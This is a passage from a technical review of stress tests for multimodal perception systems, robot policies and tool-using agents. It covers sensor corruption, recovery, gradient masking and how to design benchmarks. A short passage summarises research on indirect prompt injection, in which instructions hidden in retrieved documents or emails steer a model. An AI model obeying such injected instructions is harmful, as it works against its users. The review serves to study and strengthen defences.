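Memory raised the share that BEVerse kept but lowered the share that BEVFormer kept. Xie and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate in BEVFormer, which updates one stored summary of the past, like the running average. BEVerse uses a fixed number of recent frames, so a bad frame eventually drops out completely. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

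BEVFormer still scored higher under corruption with memory than without it, so its lower ratio is misleading in the same way as some ratios in MultiCorrupt. BEVerse without memory did poorly even on clean images, so only part of its large gain from memory comes from handling corruption better.

How long the fault lasts also matters. In example scenes, BEVFormer could still predict objects in a camera's view after losing a single frame, but it struggled when the camera stayed dark for several frames in a row.

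A third detector, SOLOFusion, has versions with a short memory, a long memory and both. When cameras failed, these kept 65.0%, 65.1% and 70.7% of their clean scores, respectively. When frames went missing at random, they kept 56.2%, 51.3% and 64.4%, so the long memory alone did worse than the short one. The version with both also used a different method of sampling training data, which may explain part of its lead. The extended study, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), concludes that using past frames extensively significantly improves robustness. The results for BEVFormer and the long-memory SOLOFusion suggest that the benefit depends on how the detector uses those frames.

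*RoboBEV* corrupts the whole test set, so it measures only the drop in performance. *OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing recovery. It tests networks that forecast which parts of the space around a car will be occupied over the next three seconds. Their input is a series of three-dimensional maps, one of the present and several of the past, spaced half a second apart. The tests corrupt the present map alone, the present map and the one before it, or only the past maps. The last case represents the moment just after a fault, when the newest map is correct again but the stored ones are still corrupted.

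With clean input, the network COME scored 34.5% for overlap between its forecast and the true map. When the tests corrupted the maps directly, the score fell to 31.2% with only the present map corrupted, 30.8% with the previous one corrupted too, and 33.7% with only the past corrupted. A clean present map therefore removed about three-quarters of the loss seen when both were corrupted. Corrupting only the past did the least harm in 14 of the 15 combinations of network and dataset.

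Zheng and colleagues also corrupted one map at a time. Corrupting the current map lowered the networks' scores by 17 to 23% on average. Corrupting the earliest map that all the networks use, probably the one from 1.5 seconds earlier, reduced scores by between 0.1 and 1.2%.

These networks recover quickly because they depend little on past inputs. For the same reason, clean past inputs do little to protect them while the present input is bad. A further experiment on the network I²-World suggests that its stored maps may not even provide much information about the past. Replacing the maps' features with blurred copies of the present raised the scene reconstruction score from 81.9 to between 83.4 and 83.8. This experiment covers only the step before forecasting, but it shows that a network with a memory input doesn't necessarily use it to get information about the past.

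### Predicting the present from the past

Averaging always mixes some of the bad input into the result. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, instead predict what the present should look like and use the new images to correct the prediction. One network takes the previous features and the car's own movement, and predicts the current features $f_t^{\text{pred}}$. A second network $A$ searches the new, possibly corrupted features $f_t^{\text{new}}$ for information that fits this prediction:

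$$f_t = f_t^{\text{pred}} + \alpha\, A\big(f_t^{\text{pred}}, f_t^{\text{new}}\big).$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is meant to fall when the new images are badly corrupted.

In a comparison on corrupted images, a model without memory scored 15.5 for overlap between predicted and true vehicle positions. Two ways of merging past data with the corrupted current images scored 20.2 and 22.3, while predicting from past data alone scored 30.1. Here too, a damaged source did more harm than a missing one. But a prediction from the past can't include a car that has just come into view, so *RESBev* still uses the current images. Adding them raised the scores of four detectors by 8 to 9%.

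After repair, *RESBev* with the detector LSS scored between 28.3 and 28.4 whether the problem was fog, snow, darkness, bright light, noise, lost frames or failed cameras. Such uniform scores suggest that the result depends mainly on the prediction, whatever the images contain. How fully performance recovers depends on the detector. LSS loses little compared with its score of 33.3 on clean images with *RESBev*, but SimpleBEV falls from 55.9 to about 33.

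When Zhuo and colleagues corrupted 50 frames in a row, the scores fell by at most 2%. If the output came almost entirely from past frames, it should get worse the longer the fault lasts, so either the new images contribute more than the uniform scores suggest or the test scenes change slowly. The test doesn't measure recovery because the corruption never ends. Adding clean frames at the end would show how quickly the detector returns to its score of 33.3.

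### A fault in the middle of a task

A robot can't start again when a fault occurs halfway through a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of such faults on a simulated robot arm with 14 control networks, called policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Each of the 8,000 test cases consists of two runs with the same starting state and the same actions until the gripper approaches its target. One run then continues normally, while in the other something changes, such as the target's position, the camera angle or the amount of image noise.

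The change lowered every policy's success rate by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Each policy failed between 20.8% and 56.1% of the tasks it completed without the change. Sensor noise was especially harmful to the Fast-WAM policy, whose success rate fell from 43.4% to 0.3%.

For shifts of the camera, Zhang and colleagues also ran three policies with the new angle from the start.

| Policy | Success, original angle | New angle from the start | New angle midway |
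|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

A fault introduced midway did less harm than the same fault present from the start, probably because the robot had already done part of the work. The averages also don't show changes on individual tasks. When the angle shifted midway, HiMem-WAM failed 66 tasks that it had completed with the original angle and completed 67 that it had failed, so its average barely changed.

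These policies plan several movements at once and carry them out before they process another image. X-VLA did worse when it processed images more often. It completed 39.2% of the changed tasks when it processed a new image after every sixteenth movement, but only 10.8% when it processed one after every second movement.

Repairing the images helped somewhat. Across 300 cases, X-VLA completed 66.7% of tasks without sensor noise and 40.7% with it. Software that checks each image and, if necessary, removes noise and fills in damaged areas raised success with noise to 47.7%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. It turned 33 failures into successes but also 12 successes into failures. Repairing every image without checking it first worked about equally well, at 47.3%.

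*LIBERO-MAX* never reverses the changes it makes, so it measures whether a policy can adapt to a lasting change, not whether it recovers after a temporary one. The same paired design could measure recovery if the noise stopped after a set number of steps.

### Which sensor is worth restoring?

When several sensors are damaged, a system may have time to restore only one, for example by requesting the data again. The most useful one to restore isn't always the most damaged, because another sensor may provide the same information, and the error may come from a sensor that is only slightly damaged.

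Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents*, estimate the benefit of restoring each sensor before requesting it. Their main experiment recognises the activities of warehouse workers from three motion sensors, worn on the left, the right and the trunk. The system can accept its current answer, request one sensor's data again, or hand the decision to a fallback such as a supervisor. Let $r$ be the estimated probability that the current answer is wrong, and $b_j$ the expected reduction in errors from restoring sensor $j$. A wrong answer costs 1, a request 0.10 and a handoff 0.30, so the expected costs are

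$$\text{accept: } r, \qquad \text{request } j\text{: } (r - b_j) + 0.10, \qquad \text{hand off: } 0.30 .$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.50, the left sensor has failed completely and the trunk sensor has lost a fifth of its data. If restoring the left sensor would reduce the risk by 0.05 and restoring the trunk sensor would reduce it by 0.35, the two requests cost 0.55 and 0.25. The best action is to request data from the trunk sensor, even though it is less damaged. Restoring a sensor can also increase the risk, because it sometimes turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

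To train the system to predict these benefits, the researchers damaged recorded data, restored one sensor at a time and noted whether the answer changed. On new people, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 33.0% to 13.8%. The system's expected cost was 24.7% lower than that of a policy that took each action equally often but at random.

The comparison with random choice is only weak evidence that the system chooses sensors well. In the tests of complete loss, missing packets and delay, only one sensor was faulty, so restoring either of the others would have changed nothing, and always choosing the most damaged sensor would have been right. The experimenters also gave the system quality scores for each sensor, which a real system would have to estimate. Guo and colleagues trained and tested the system on the same types and strengths of damage, and they note that other faults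 would need separate tests.

### Bringing a physical system back to safety

A car cannot be restored to an earlier state the way software can, so recovery in a physical system requires correcting the estimate and then moving the vehicle back to safety.

Checkpointing helps the system recover its estimate. The system regularly saves the estimate along with recent sensor data and control commands. When it detects a fault, it goes back to a checkpoint from before the fault and uses the recorded wheel speeds and steering to calculate where the car should be now, leaving out the suspect sensor.

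In the running-average example, returning to the value from before the fault removes the error of 4.1 at once. If the system had saved a new checkpoint after the third bad reading and deleted the old one, it would restore an error of 2.7 and still need ten clean steps. The system therefore has to keep checkpoints for longer than a fault can go undetected. But small errors add up as the system calculates forward from an old checkpoint to the present. An error of 0.2 metres a second in speed becomes an error of 2 metres in position after ten seconds.

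The second part is recovery control, in which a controller uses the repaired estimate to steer the vehicle back into a safe region, such as its lane, before it can do harm. The time available may be short. A car that drifts sideways at 0.3 metres a second takes three seconds to cover the 0.9 metres in the GPS example. If steering back takes half that time, the system has 1.5 seconds to detect the fault and repair its estimate.

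A test of such a system should therefore vary how long detection takes. It should also count a run as a failure to recover if the car leaves the road, even if the estimate later becomes accurate again. Stopping safely can be better than continuing, but sudden braking after a false alarm can cause an accident.

### Agents with faulty tools

An AI agent that uses tools, such as a search engine or a booking service, also combines several sources. The tools' outputs normally stay in the text the model reads at each step, so a wrong output can affect later steps even after the tool works again.

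*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery from such faults with ToolMaze, a benchmark with 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks that require several tool calls. Some tasks have several valid routes to the goal, while others have only one. The tests use four types of fault, which differ in whether they are visible and whether they last.

| Fault | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
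| Visible, temporary | A timeout on the first call | Try again |
| Visible, permanent | A "not found" error on every call | Use another tool, or stop if there is none |
| Hidden, temporary | A negative stock count on the first call | Notice the error and try again |
| Hidden, permanent | A negative stock count on every call | Notice the error and use another tool, or stop |

A hidden fault produces correctly formatted output with the wrong content, so the agent has to consider whether the content makes sense.

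Where a task offers alternative tools, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. The table gives the percentage of tasks that three of the models completed. "Warned" means that the prompt included a warning that tools might fail.

| Model | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Hidden, temporary | Hidden, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
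| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, warned | 44.5 | 48.8 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Without a warning, the models failed almost every task with a hidden fault, and it made little difference whether the fault was temporary. When it was, a second call would have returned the correct value, but the models apparently didn't make one because nothing indicated that the first value was wrong, so the source's recovery didn't help them.

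Success rates mix recovery with general ability, so Zhu and colleagues also report a recovery rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent overcame a fault out of those in which it encountered one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 27.7% of visible permanent faults but only 7.1% of hidden ones. For MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 24.2% and 9.2%. Across the models, the recovery rate was around 37% lower for hidden faults. That figure probably means percentage points, since both of these models lost well over half of their recovery rate.

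The warning raised Claude's recovery rates for permanent faults to 38.9% and 26.6%, and MiniMax's to 27.8% and 12.1%. It hardly changed Claude's success on tasks without a fault. Much of Claude's weakness therefore came from not checking outputs it was able to judge. Claude still failed about three-quarters of the tasks with hidden faults.

Larger models recovered better, but ToolMaze found that recovery improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than basic task success did. The models in the table are from 2026, and several developers have since released newer ones.

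A negative stock count is impossible, so an agent can recognise the error without any other information. Only a second source could reveal a price that is wrong but plausible, so a low recovery rate after this kind of error would point to a weakness in the agent only if contrary evidence reached it in time.

### When trying again does more harm

Retrying is the right response to a temporary fault if the tool only looks something up, but it is riskier if the tool changes something. Suppose an agent tries to book a flight and gets a timeout instead of a confirmation. The request may have failed, or the booking may have succeeded and only the reply was lost. If the booking succeeded, retrying books the flight twice.

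An action is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but raising it by 2 degrees isn't. A booking service can make repeated requests safe by attaching a unique number to each order. If the same number arrives again, the service returns the original result instead of booking a second seat.

This prevents duplicates, but it isn't recovery. If the agent booked the wrong date because of a hidden fault, repeating the request safely returns the same wrong booking. If the agent switches to another airline's tool after the timeout, the second airline doesn't have the first order number, and the customer may pay for two flights. To recover, the agent has to find out what happened and then cancel or correct it. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

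The four measurements apply here too. The time to return is measured in extra tool calls, and the remaining damage includes unwanted bookings and payments. A test that checks only whether the customer ends up with a flight would count the double booking as a complete recovery.

ToolMaze includes tools that book flights and send emails, but it doesn't test what happens when an action succeeds and its confirmation is lost. When its rules trigger a fault, it returns a prepared reply instead of passing the request to the simulated tool, so the action never takes place and retrying is harmless. A test of this case would have to carry out the booking, withhold the confirmation and count the bookings at the end.

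## What makes a stress test give a misleading result?

A tester can damage an input correctly, score the outputs correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. As described earlier, a ratio can rank the worse of two detectors first, and simulated weather can differ from real weather in ways that matter. Other mistakes are harder to notice because every number in the results is accurate.

### A source that the system ignores

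A system that never uses a source will pass any test that damages only that source. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, met this problem when they tested ten policies for a simulated robot arm, like those in *LIBERO-MAX*, under seven kinds of change. Moving the camera lowered the success rate by 62 percentage points on average. Rewording the instruction lowered it by 25 points, less than any other change except a new background.

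A small drop in performance after an instruction is reworded could mean that a policy interprets paraphrases correctly, or that it makes little use of the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues first gave the policies an empty instruction. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as before on a group of simple tasks, but much worse on long ones. They then changed the instruction's meaning, asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where a policy had learned to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in recordings the policies tended to carry out the original task.

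According to the abstract, the models tend to ignore instructions "completely", which overstates the results. Rewording the instructions lowered performance by 14 to 50 points, and the models did worse on long tasks without an instruction. A more cautious reading is that some policies can guess a simple task from the objects in view.

Removing a source and changing its meaning answer different questions, so a tester needs both.

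| How the system treats the source | Effect of removing it | Effect of changing its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it and needs it | The score falls | The output changes |
| Uses it, but has the same information elsewhere | Little or none | The output may change |
| Ignores it | None | None |

The detector TransFusion belongs in the second row. Its performance barely dropped when camera images were missing, but a printed pattern in the camera's view could still make it miss an object.

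The removal test also gives a scale for the damage. If $s_0$ is the clean score, $s_d$ the score with the source damaged and $s_r$ the score with the source removed, the share of the source's contribution that the damage destroys is

$$\frac{s_0 - s_d}{s_0 - s_r}.$$

Suppose two systems both score 90 on clean data. With a damaged camera, system A scores 88 and system B scores 80. Without the camera, A scores 87 and B scores 50. The damage destroys two-thirds of what the camera contributes to A but only a quarter of what it contributes to B. A is still the better choice if this damage is likely, but its score of 88 is weak evidence of how well it handles bad images. If the share destroyed is above 1, the system does worse with the damaged source than without it.

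Robustness can also come from a different input than the tester assumes. In *LIBERO-Plus*, several policies' success rates fell by only about 10 points when the lighting changed. Blacking out all the cameras reduced success to nearly zero, so the policies did need images. But when Fei and colleagues blacked out only the camera that views the whole scene, three policies completed 43 to 67% of their tasks using the robot's wrist camera. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points under changed lighting, while a version without the wrist camera lost 27.

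The same mistake occurs in security tests. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, studied attacks that hide instructions in the documents or emails a model retrieves. They warn that a model can seem secure when it is just bad at following instructions. Such a model may fail to obey the attacker for the same reason it fails to obey the user.

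### An attack that is too weak

A low success rate for an optimised attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack is good at finding harmful changes. Some defences cause gradient masking, where the gradient becomes useless to PGD but the model is no safer.

Suppose the linear detector from the earlier example, which was attacked by shifting every image value by 0.03, now has a defence that rounds each value to the nearest 0.01. A tiny change almost never alters a rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. PGD therefore leaves the image unchanged, and the test shows no successful attacks. But a shift of 0.03 still moves every rounded value by 0.03, so the old attack works as well as before. An attacker can find it by running the model with the rounding in place but computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

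Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this method and two others on nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all reported to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Some of these contained steps like the rounding above, some added randomness, and some passed the input through so many successive computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. For the defences that added randomness, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws.

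The new attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely, cutting their accuracy to between 0 and 9%, and defeated the seventh partly, cutting its accuracy to 55%. The figures for the six leave out the adversarial training that three of them could add. The two defences that didn't mask gradients both used adversarial training, and they kept accuracies of 47% and 15% under attack.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is too weak:

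- An attack with one step does more harm than an attack with many.
- An attack without access to the model's gradient does more harm than one with full access.
- Random changes cause errors where the optimised attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails.

The last sign needs adjusting if the attacker controls only one source. Even when the image can contain anything, the system may still get the right answer from intact LiDAR data, so the attack will probably fail in some cases. But an unlimited budget also allows a black image or any image from another scene. If either causes more errors than the optimised attack, the search has failed to find the strongest attack.

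An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no new defences were tested against one in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. But these tests were often inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 published defences they chose, nearly all of which had reported results against adaptive attacks.

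Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original tests. Some designers had reused an attack that worked against an older defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. For example, they attacked several defences that detect unusual inputs by searching for a change that gave the input the same internal features as an ordinary input from another class. A similar attack might get past a consistency check that compares features.

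Testing against a fixed set of attacks can still give misleading results with newer models. Shi and colleagues found that many defences for Gemini did well against such a set but failed against slightly altered versions of the same attacks.

Some of the fusion results described earlier deserve the same scrutiny. Yang and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the odd-one-out defence, but used only ten PGD steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, as many as the search needed to converge. A longer attack might lower the defended scores. *FDSNet* switches between two kinds of fusion when a disagreement score passes 0.5. Testing it would require an attack designed for that switch, because within either mode the gradient of the detection error doesn't indicate how to push the score past the threshold.

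### Averages over several attacks

Even with strong attacks, the way a tester combines their results can flatter the system. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the system is still right on input $i$ under attack $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ inputs and $m$ attacks, three summaries are possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_j c_{ij} \;\le\; \min_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}.$$

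When a stress test uses several attacks, accuracy can be reported under the worst attack for each input, under the single attack that does the most harm overall, or as an average across attacks. These figures can differ greatly if the attacks succeed on different inputs. Suppose three attacks each defeat 30 of 100 scenes, with no overlap. The average and the worst single attack both leave 70 scenes correct, but using the worst attack for each scene leaves only 10.

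The earlier *FusionAudit* results show the same pattern. The deep-fusion models still answer 69% of questions correctly when averaged over the five attacks, 43% under the most successful single attack, and 24% when each question is tested against all five and counted as correct only if the answer is right every time. The last figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can first try all five attacks on a copy of the model.

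Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten image classifiers from a public robustness ranking that limits how much any single pixel value may change. When Talluri also used two other measures of the size of a change, the share of images classified correctly fell by 12.3 percentage points on average and by 23.5 points under the least favourable measure.

Talluri reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness in the abstract, but an 11.2-point gap in the results section. The 23.5 points are the drop from the original score to the worst case. Both figures depend on the limits chosen for each measure, since no common scale makes the measures equally strict. Talluri also takes the worst measure for the whole model rather than for each image, so the true worst-case score could be even lower.

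The review also describes a larger benchmark from 2023, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. The models' worst-case scores were below random guessing, even where their average scores had improved. This can happen because an attacker can steer a model away from the right answer, while a random guess is sometimes right.

### Scores from different protocols

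A comparison between two systems can mislead even if both sets of scores are correct. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) proposes small networks that correct the features of a finished camera-LiDAR detector just before it fuses them. One of the paper's tables covers 21 corruptions on nuScenes and includes these averages.

| Detector | Severity | Average mAP under corruption |
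|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | All five levels | 62.9 |
| RoboFusion-L | All five levels | 63.9 |
| MoME | Level 2 only | 62.2 |
| MoME with repair | Level 2 only | 63.2 |

The repair seems to move MoME ahead of DeepInteraction, but scores at level 2 aren't comparable with scores averaged over five levels, because level 2 is milder than that average. Thai and colleagues acknowledge this and call rankings across the two groups "contextual", although they also mark the best scores in each row, as on a leaderboard.

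Suppose detector A scores 78, 74, 68, 58 and 42 at the five levels, and detector B scores 79, 76, 72, 66 and 57. B is better at every level, but A appears to win if someone compares A's level 2 score of 74 with B's average of 70.

Results can also mislead when tests simulate the same corruption in different ways. Under LiDAR crosstalk, MoME scores 10.8 at level 2, while the three other fusion detectors in the table average 67 to 69 over all five levels. MoME may be unusually sensitive to crosstalk, or the tests may have simulated it differently.

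The fair comparison is between MoME with and without the repair, because Thai and colleagues ran both versions on the same samples with the same damage. The repair raised the average score by 1.00 point, but scores improved under only 11 of the 21 corruptions, and the median change was 0.17. Strong sunlight (+6.56) and crosstalk (+5.51) account for more than half of the net gain. Even with the repair, MoME scores only 16.3 under crosstalk, which is close to useless.

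The gain on KITTI is larger and just as concentrated. Across 20 corruptions at all five levels, the repair raised another detector's average precision by a mean of 3.36 points. Gains of 15 to 20 points each on snow, rain and fog account for about four-fifths of that increase. The gain on the other 17 corruptions averages 0.7 points. The repair would therefore probably help a buyer in a snowy country much more than one in a dry country.

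The repair also lowered MoME's clean score on nuScenes from 71.19 to 70.65. Thai and colleagues point out that a lower clean score automatically reduces the relative loss under corruption. That loss fell from 12.6% to 10.5%, but the lower clean score alone would have reduced it to 11.9%, so about a third of the apparent improvement comes from doing worse on clean data.

To avoid these problems, a tester can rerun the older system under the new protocol and report the score for each corruption beside the average. If a rerun isn't possible, the published score belongs in a separate table.

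### Contrary evidence that arrives too late

When an agent acts on false information, a tester may conclude that it stubbornly ignored the evidence against it. That conclusion requires the evidence to have reached the agent in time. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, turn this into a condition that a tester can check for each run. Let $T_E$ be the step at which enough contrary evidence has become visible to the agent, and $T_S$ the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact, rightly or wrongly. A run tests how the agent handles contrary evidence before it acts only if

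$$T_E < T_S .$$

Information related to the fact counts as evidence only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the source of the false claim, concerns the same item and the same request, and is unaffected by the fault. It must also be enough to refute the false claim, given what the agent already knows.

He et al. tested five agents on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In one type of fault, the agent changes a flight booking and the tool reports success, but the booking stays the same. The agent can discover this by looking up the booking again. Some agents checked before telling the customer that the change had gone through, some checked afterwards, and some never checked. The benchmark includes only cases in which the agent could have found the evidence in time, but this doesn't ensure that the agent looked for it.

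The agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 44 of those 101, they saw the unchanged booking, 17 times before first using the report and 27 times after. In the other 57, they never saw it. This breakdown, which follows from the published figures, shows how much timing matters.

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
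| Before first use | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| After first use | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |
| All runs | 141 | 101 (72%) |

The 72% figure is more than double the rate at which agents disregard contrary evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs but never looked at the booking, so its score doesn't measure how it treats contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in one of them.

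Failing to check is also a weakness, but it needs a different fix. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to look at the booking again, runs with timely evidence fell from 54 to 0 out of 115, and runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. A developer might therefore fix much of the problem by changing the tool's interface. He and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't prove that timing alone made the difference, because an agent that checks early may also be more careful in other ways.

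A different fault supports the harsher conclusion. The tool gave the agents a booking whose return flight left before the outbound flight. Both dates appeared in the same reply, so the agents always had the evidence in time, yet they relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

Judging only the agent's final position would hide these differences. In 17 runs, the agent saw the unchanged booking first but relied on the false report anyway, and in 14 of those it still endorsed the report at the end. In another 27 runs, it saw the booking too late, and in 26 of those it no longer endorsed the report at the end. The second group looks better at the end, although the agent had already acted on the false report in all 27 runs.

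Measuring when an agent begins to rely on false information takes care. He et al. had three people label 120 runs independently and sent every disagreement to a fourth, even if two of the three agreed. They then tried several automated methods on the same runs. A language model given a description of the fault recognised reliance reasonably well, but it found the exact step where reliance began in only 49% of cases. It also reported reliance in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had seen the false information but not relied on it, apparently because it did not distinguish the presence of the fault from its effect.

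### A label that no longer fits

Testers can reuse the original labels when they add fog that leaves a pedestrian visible, but some changes to the input also change the right answer. If an image shows a cyclist to the left of a bus, the answer to "Is the cyclist to the left of the bus?" is yes, but mirroring the image changes it to no.

Suppose 20 of 100 test questions are about left and right, and the tester mirrors the images but keeps the old labels. A perfect system then scores 80 and appears to have lost a fifth of its performance. A system that ignores the images and has memorised the old answers keeps its full score, so it ranks above the perfect system.

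Severe damage to an input can have a similar effect. If blur makes a traffic light unreadable in the only camera that sees it, the answer "red" is no longer justified, and a system is right to abstain. Rewording a robot's instruction can also remove information it needs. If "the black bowl" becomes "the dish for soup" and the table holds two such dishes, the instruction no longer identifies the target.

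*LIBERO-Plus* shows how to prevent a misleading result when a test moves objects. One instruction asks the robot to pick up the black bowl next to the cookie box. Fei and colleagues varied the bowl's position but kept it next to the box, so the instruction still referred to the same bowl.

Where no such rule is available, people can check the labels. They should see the altered input without the original answer, and "can't tell" should be one of their options. They also need to see all the sources together, because a pedestrian who has vanished from a foggy image may still appear in the LiDAR scan. The tester then keeps the cases in which their answer matches the old label, and corrects or removes the others. The share of cases removed at each severity shows where the inputs no longer contain enough information to answer correctly, so the test no longer measures robustness.

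The metamorphic relations introduced earlier offer another check. If $T$ is the change to the input and $R$ the change that the answer should undergo, the test requires

$$f(T(x)) = R(f(x)).$$

For a slight blur, $R$ requires the answer to stay the same. For a mirrored image, $R$ requires left and right to swap in the answer, so a system that gives the same answer for the original and mirrored images fails. If the system uses a camera and a LiDAR, the tester has to mirror both inputs, because otherwise they contradict each other and $R$ no longer holds.

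A relation tests only consistency, so a system that confuses left and right in every image would pass the mirror test perfectly. Testing accuracy requires human-verified labels for at least some of the cases.

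## How is a stress test assembled, sized and reported?

Most of these mistakes are easier to prevent before the first run than to correct afterwards. The test designed here has an invented system and invented results.

A factory monitor uses a camera, a microphone and a written maintenance log to classify a pump as normal, leaking, blocked or running on a worn bearing. It can also answer "can't tell". The four states appear equally often in the test recordings, so a random guess among them is right 25% of the time. With clean inputs, the monitor is right 80% of the time.

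### The claim comes first

The claim to test is that accuracy drops by less than 10 points if any one source is noisy or contradicts the other two. No result could refute a vaguer claim, such as "the monitor is robust".

The threat model covers faults that occur without an attacker. Dust settles on the lens, other machines drown out the pump, staff mistype the log, and a network fault sometimes delivers data from the wrong pump. The tester does not search for the most harmful change, so adaptive attacks need a separate test. The tester edits stored recordings, so the test does not cover the lens or the microphone.

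| Source | Noise, at three severities | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Blur and grain | Video of a pump in a different state |
| Microphone | Recorded factory noise | Sound of a pump in a different state |
| Log | Misspelt and missing words | Log of a pump in a different state |

A missing source is a separate case. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026), which tests models on hospital data, also treats it separately.

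The monitor passes if it meets three criteria:

- For each single-source fault, the whole 95% interval for the drop in accuracy lies below 10 points. An abstention counts as not right.
- When the three sources show three different states, the monitor abstains in at least 80% of cases.
- With clean sources, it abstains in at most 5% of cases. Otherwise a monitor that always abstained would meet the second criterion.

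The tester also runs each noise operator at zero strength. The data pass through the perturbation software unchanged, so the score should match the clean one. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven robot policies under 22 perturbations, shows why this control matters. The policy π0.5 completed 97% of tasks without a perturbation but at most 76% under any perturbation at its mildest setting. One of these mildest settings only compressed the camera images to JPEG quality 90, a change people rarely notice. Adding one irrelevant object to the scene cut success to 75.5%, yet adding five cut it only to 93%. Part of the loss may therefore come from the test setup rather than the perturbations. The paper describes no zero-strength run that could settle this.

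### Counting the conditions

Each source has five settings (clean, three levels of noise, and contradictory), which gives $5^3 = 125$ combinations. The number with exactly $j$ altered sources is

$$\binom{3}{j}\,4^j .$$

| Altered sources | Conditions | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Clean inputs |
| One | 12 | 9 with noise, 3 with a contradiction |
| Two | 48 | 27 with noise in both, 18 with noise in one and a contradiction in the other, 3 with two contradictions |
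| Three | 64 | No clean source |

Testing 400 recordings under all 125 conditions would take 50,000 runs, while testing them under only the 61 conditions that alter at most two sources would take 24,400. OMD-Bench has only two settings per channel, so Al Nazi and colleagues could run all eight combinations.

The claim concerns the 12 single-source conditions, so the tester has to run those in full. The 48 pairs are also worth running in full because their results are hard to predict. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, damaged text, images and sound in 273 questions and tested 14 models. When the images were very noisy, all 14 models were less accurate with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. The experiment doesn't show why, though obviously broken text may be easier for models to disregard. A tester who ran only the most severe pairs would have missed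 the pair that lowered accuracy more.

The 18 mixed pairs need new labels. Suppose the camera shows a leak, the log describes a blockage and the sound is noisy. The monitor should answer if the sound is still clear enough to decide between them, but abstain above some noise level, which people have to judge. In the three conditions with two contradictions, the false sources show two different wrong states, so the monitor should abstain. If they showed the same wrong state, they would outnumber the good source. That case is worth testing in three extra conditions.

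A test that drops the other 64 conditions would miss any failure that occurs only when no source is clean. Some of these conditions are ordinary, such as all three sources being slightly noisy at once in a dusty, loud hall with a carelessly kept log.

A smaller plan, called a Latin square, covers every pair of settings in 25 conditions. But each pair occurs with just one setting of the third source, so the tester can't tell whether the pair or the third source caused a bad result.

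### Making severities comparable

Comparing sources at "severity 3" is meaningful only if that level is similarly severe for each. In the hospital study, the highest level adds noise to the heart trace but replaces the laboratory values with random numbers. A larger drop in performance when the laboratory values are corrupted could simply reflect the harsher setting.

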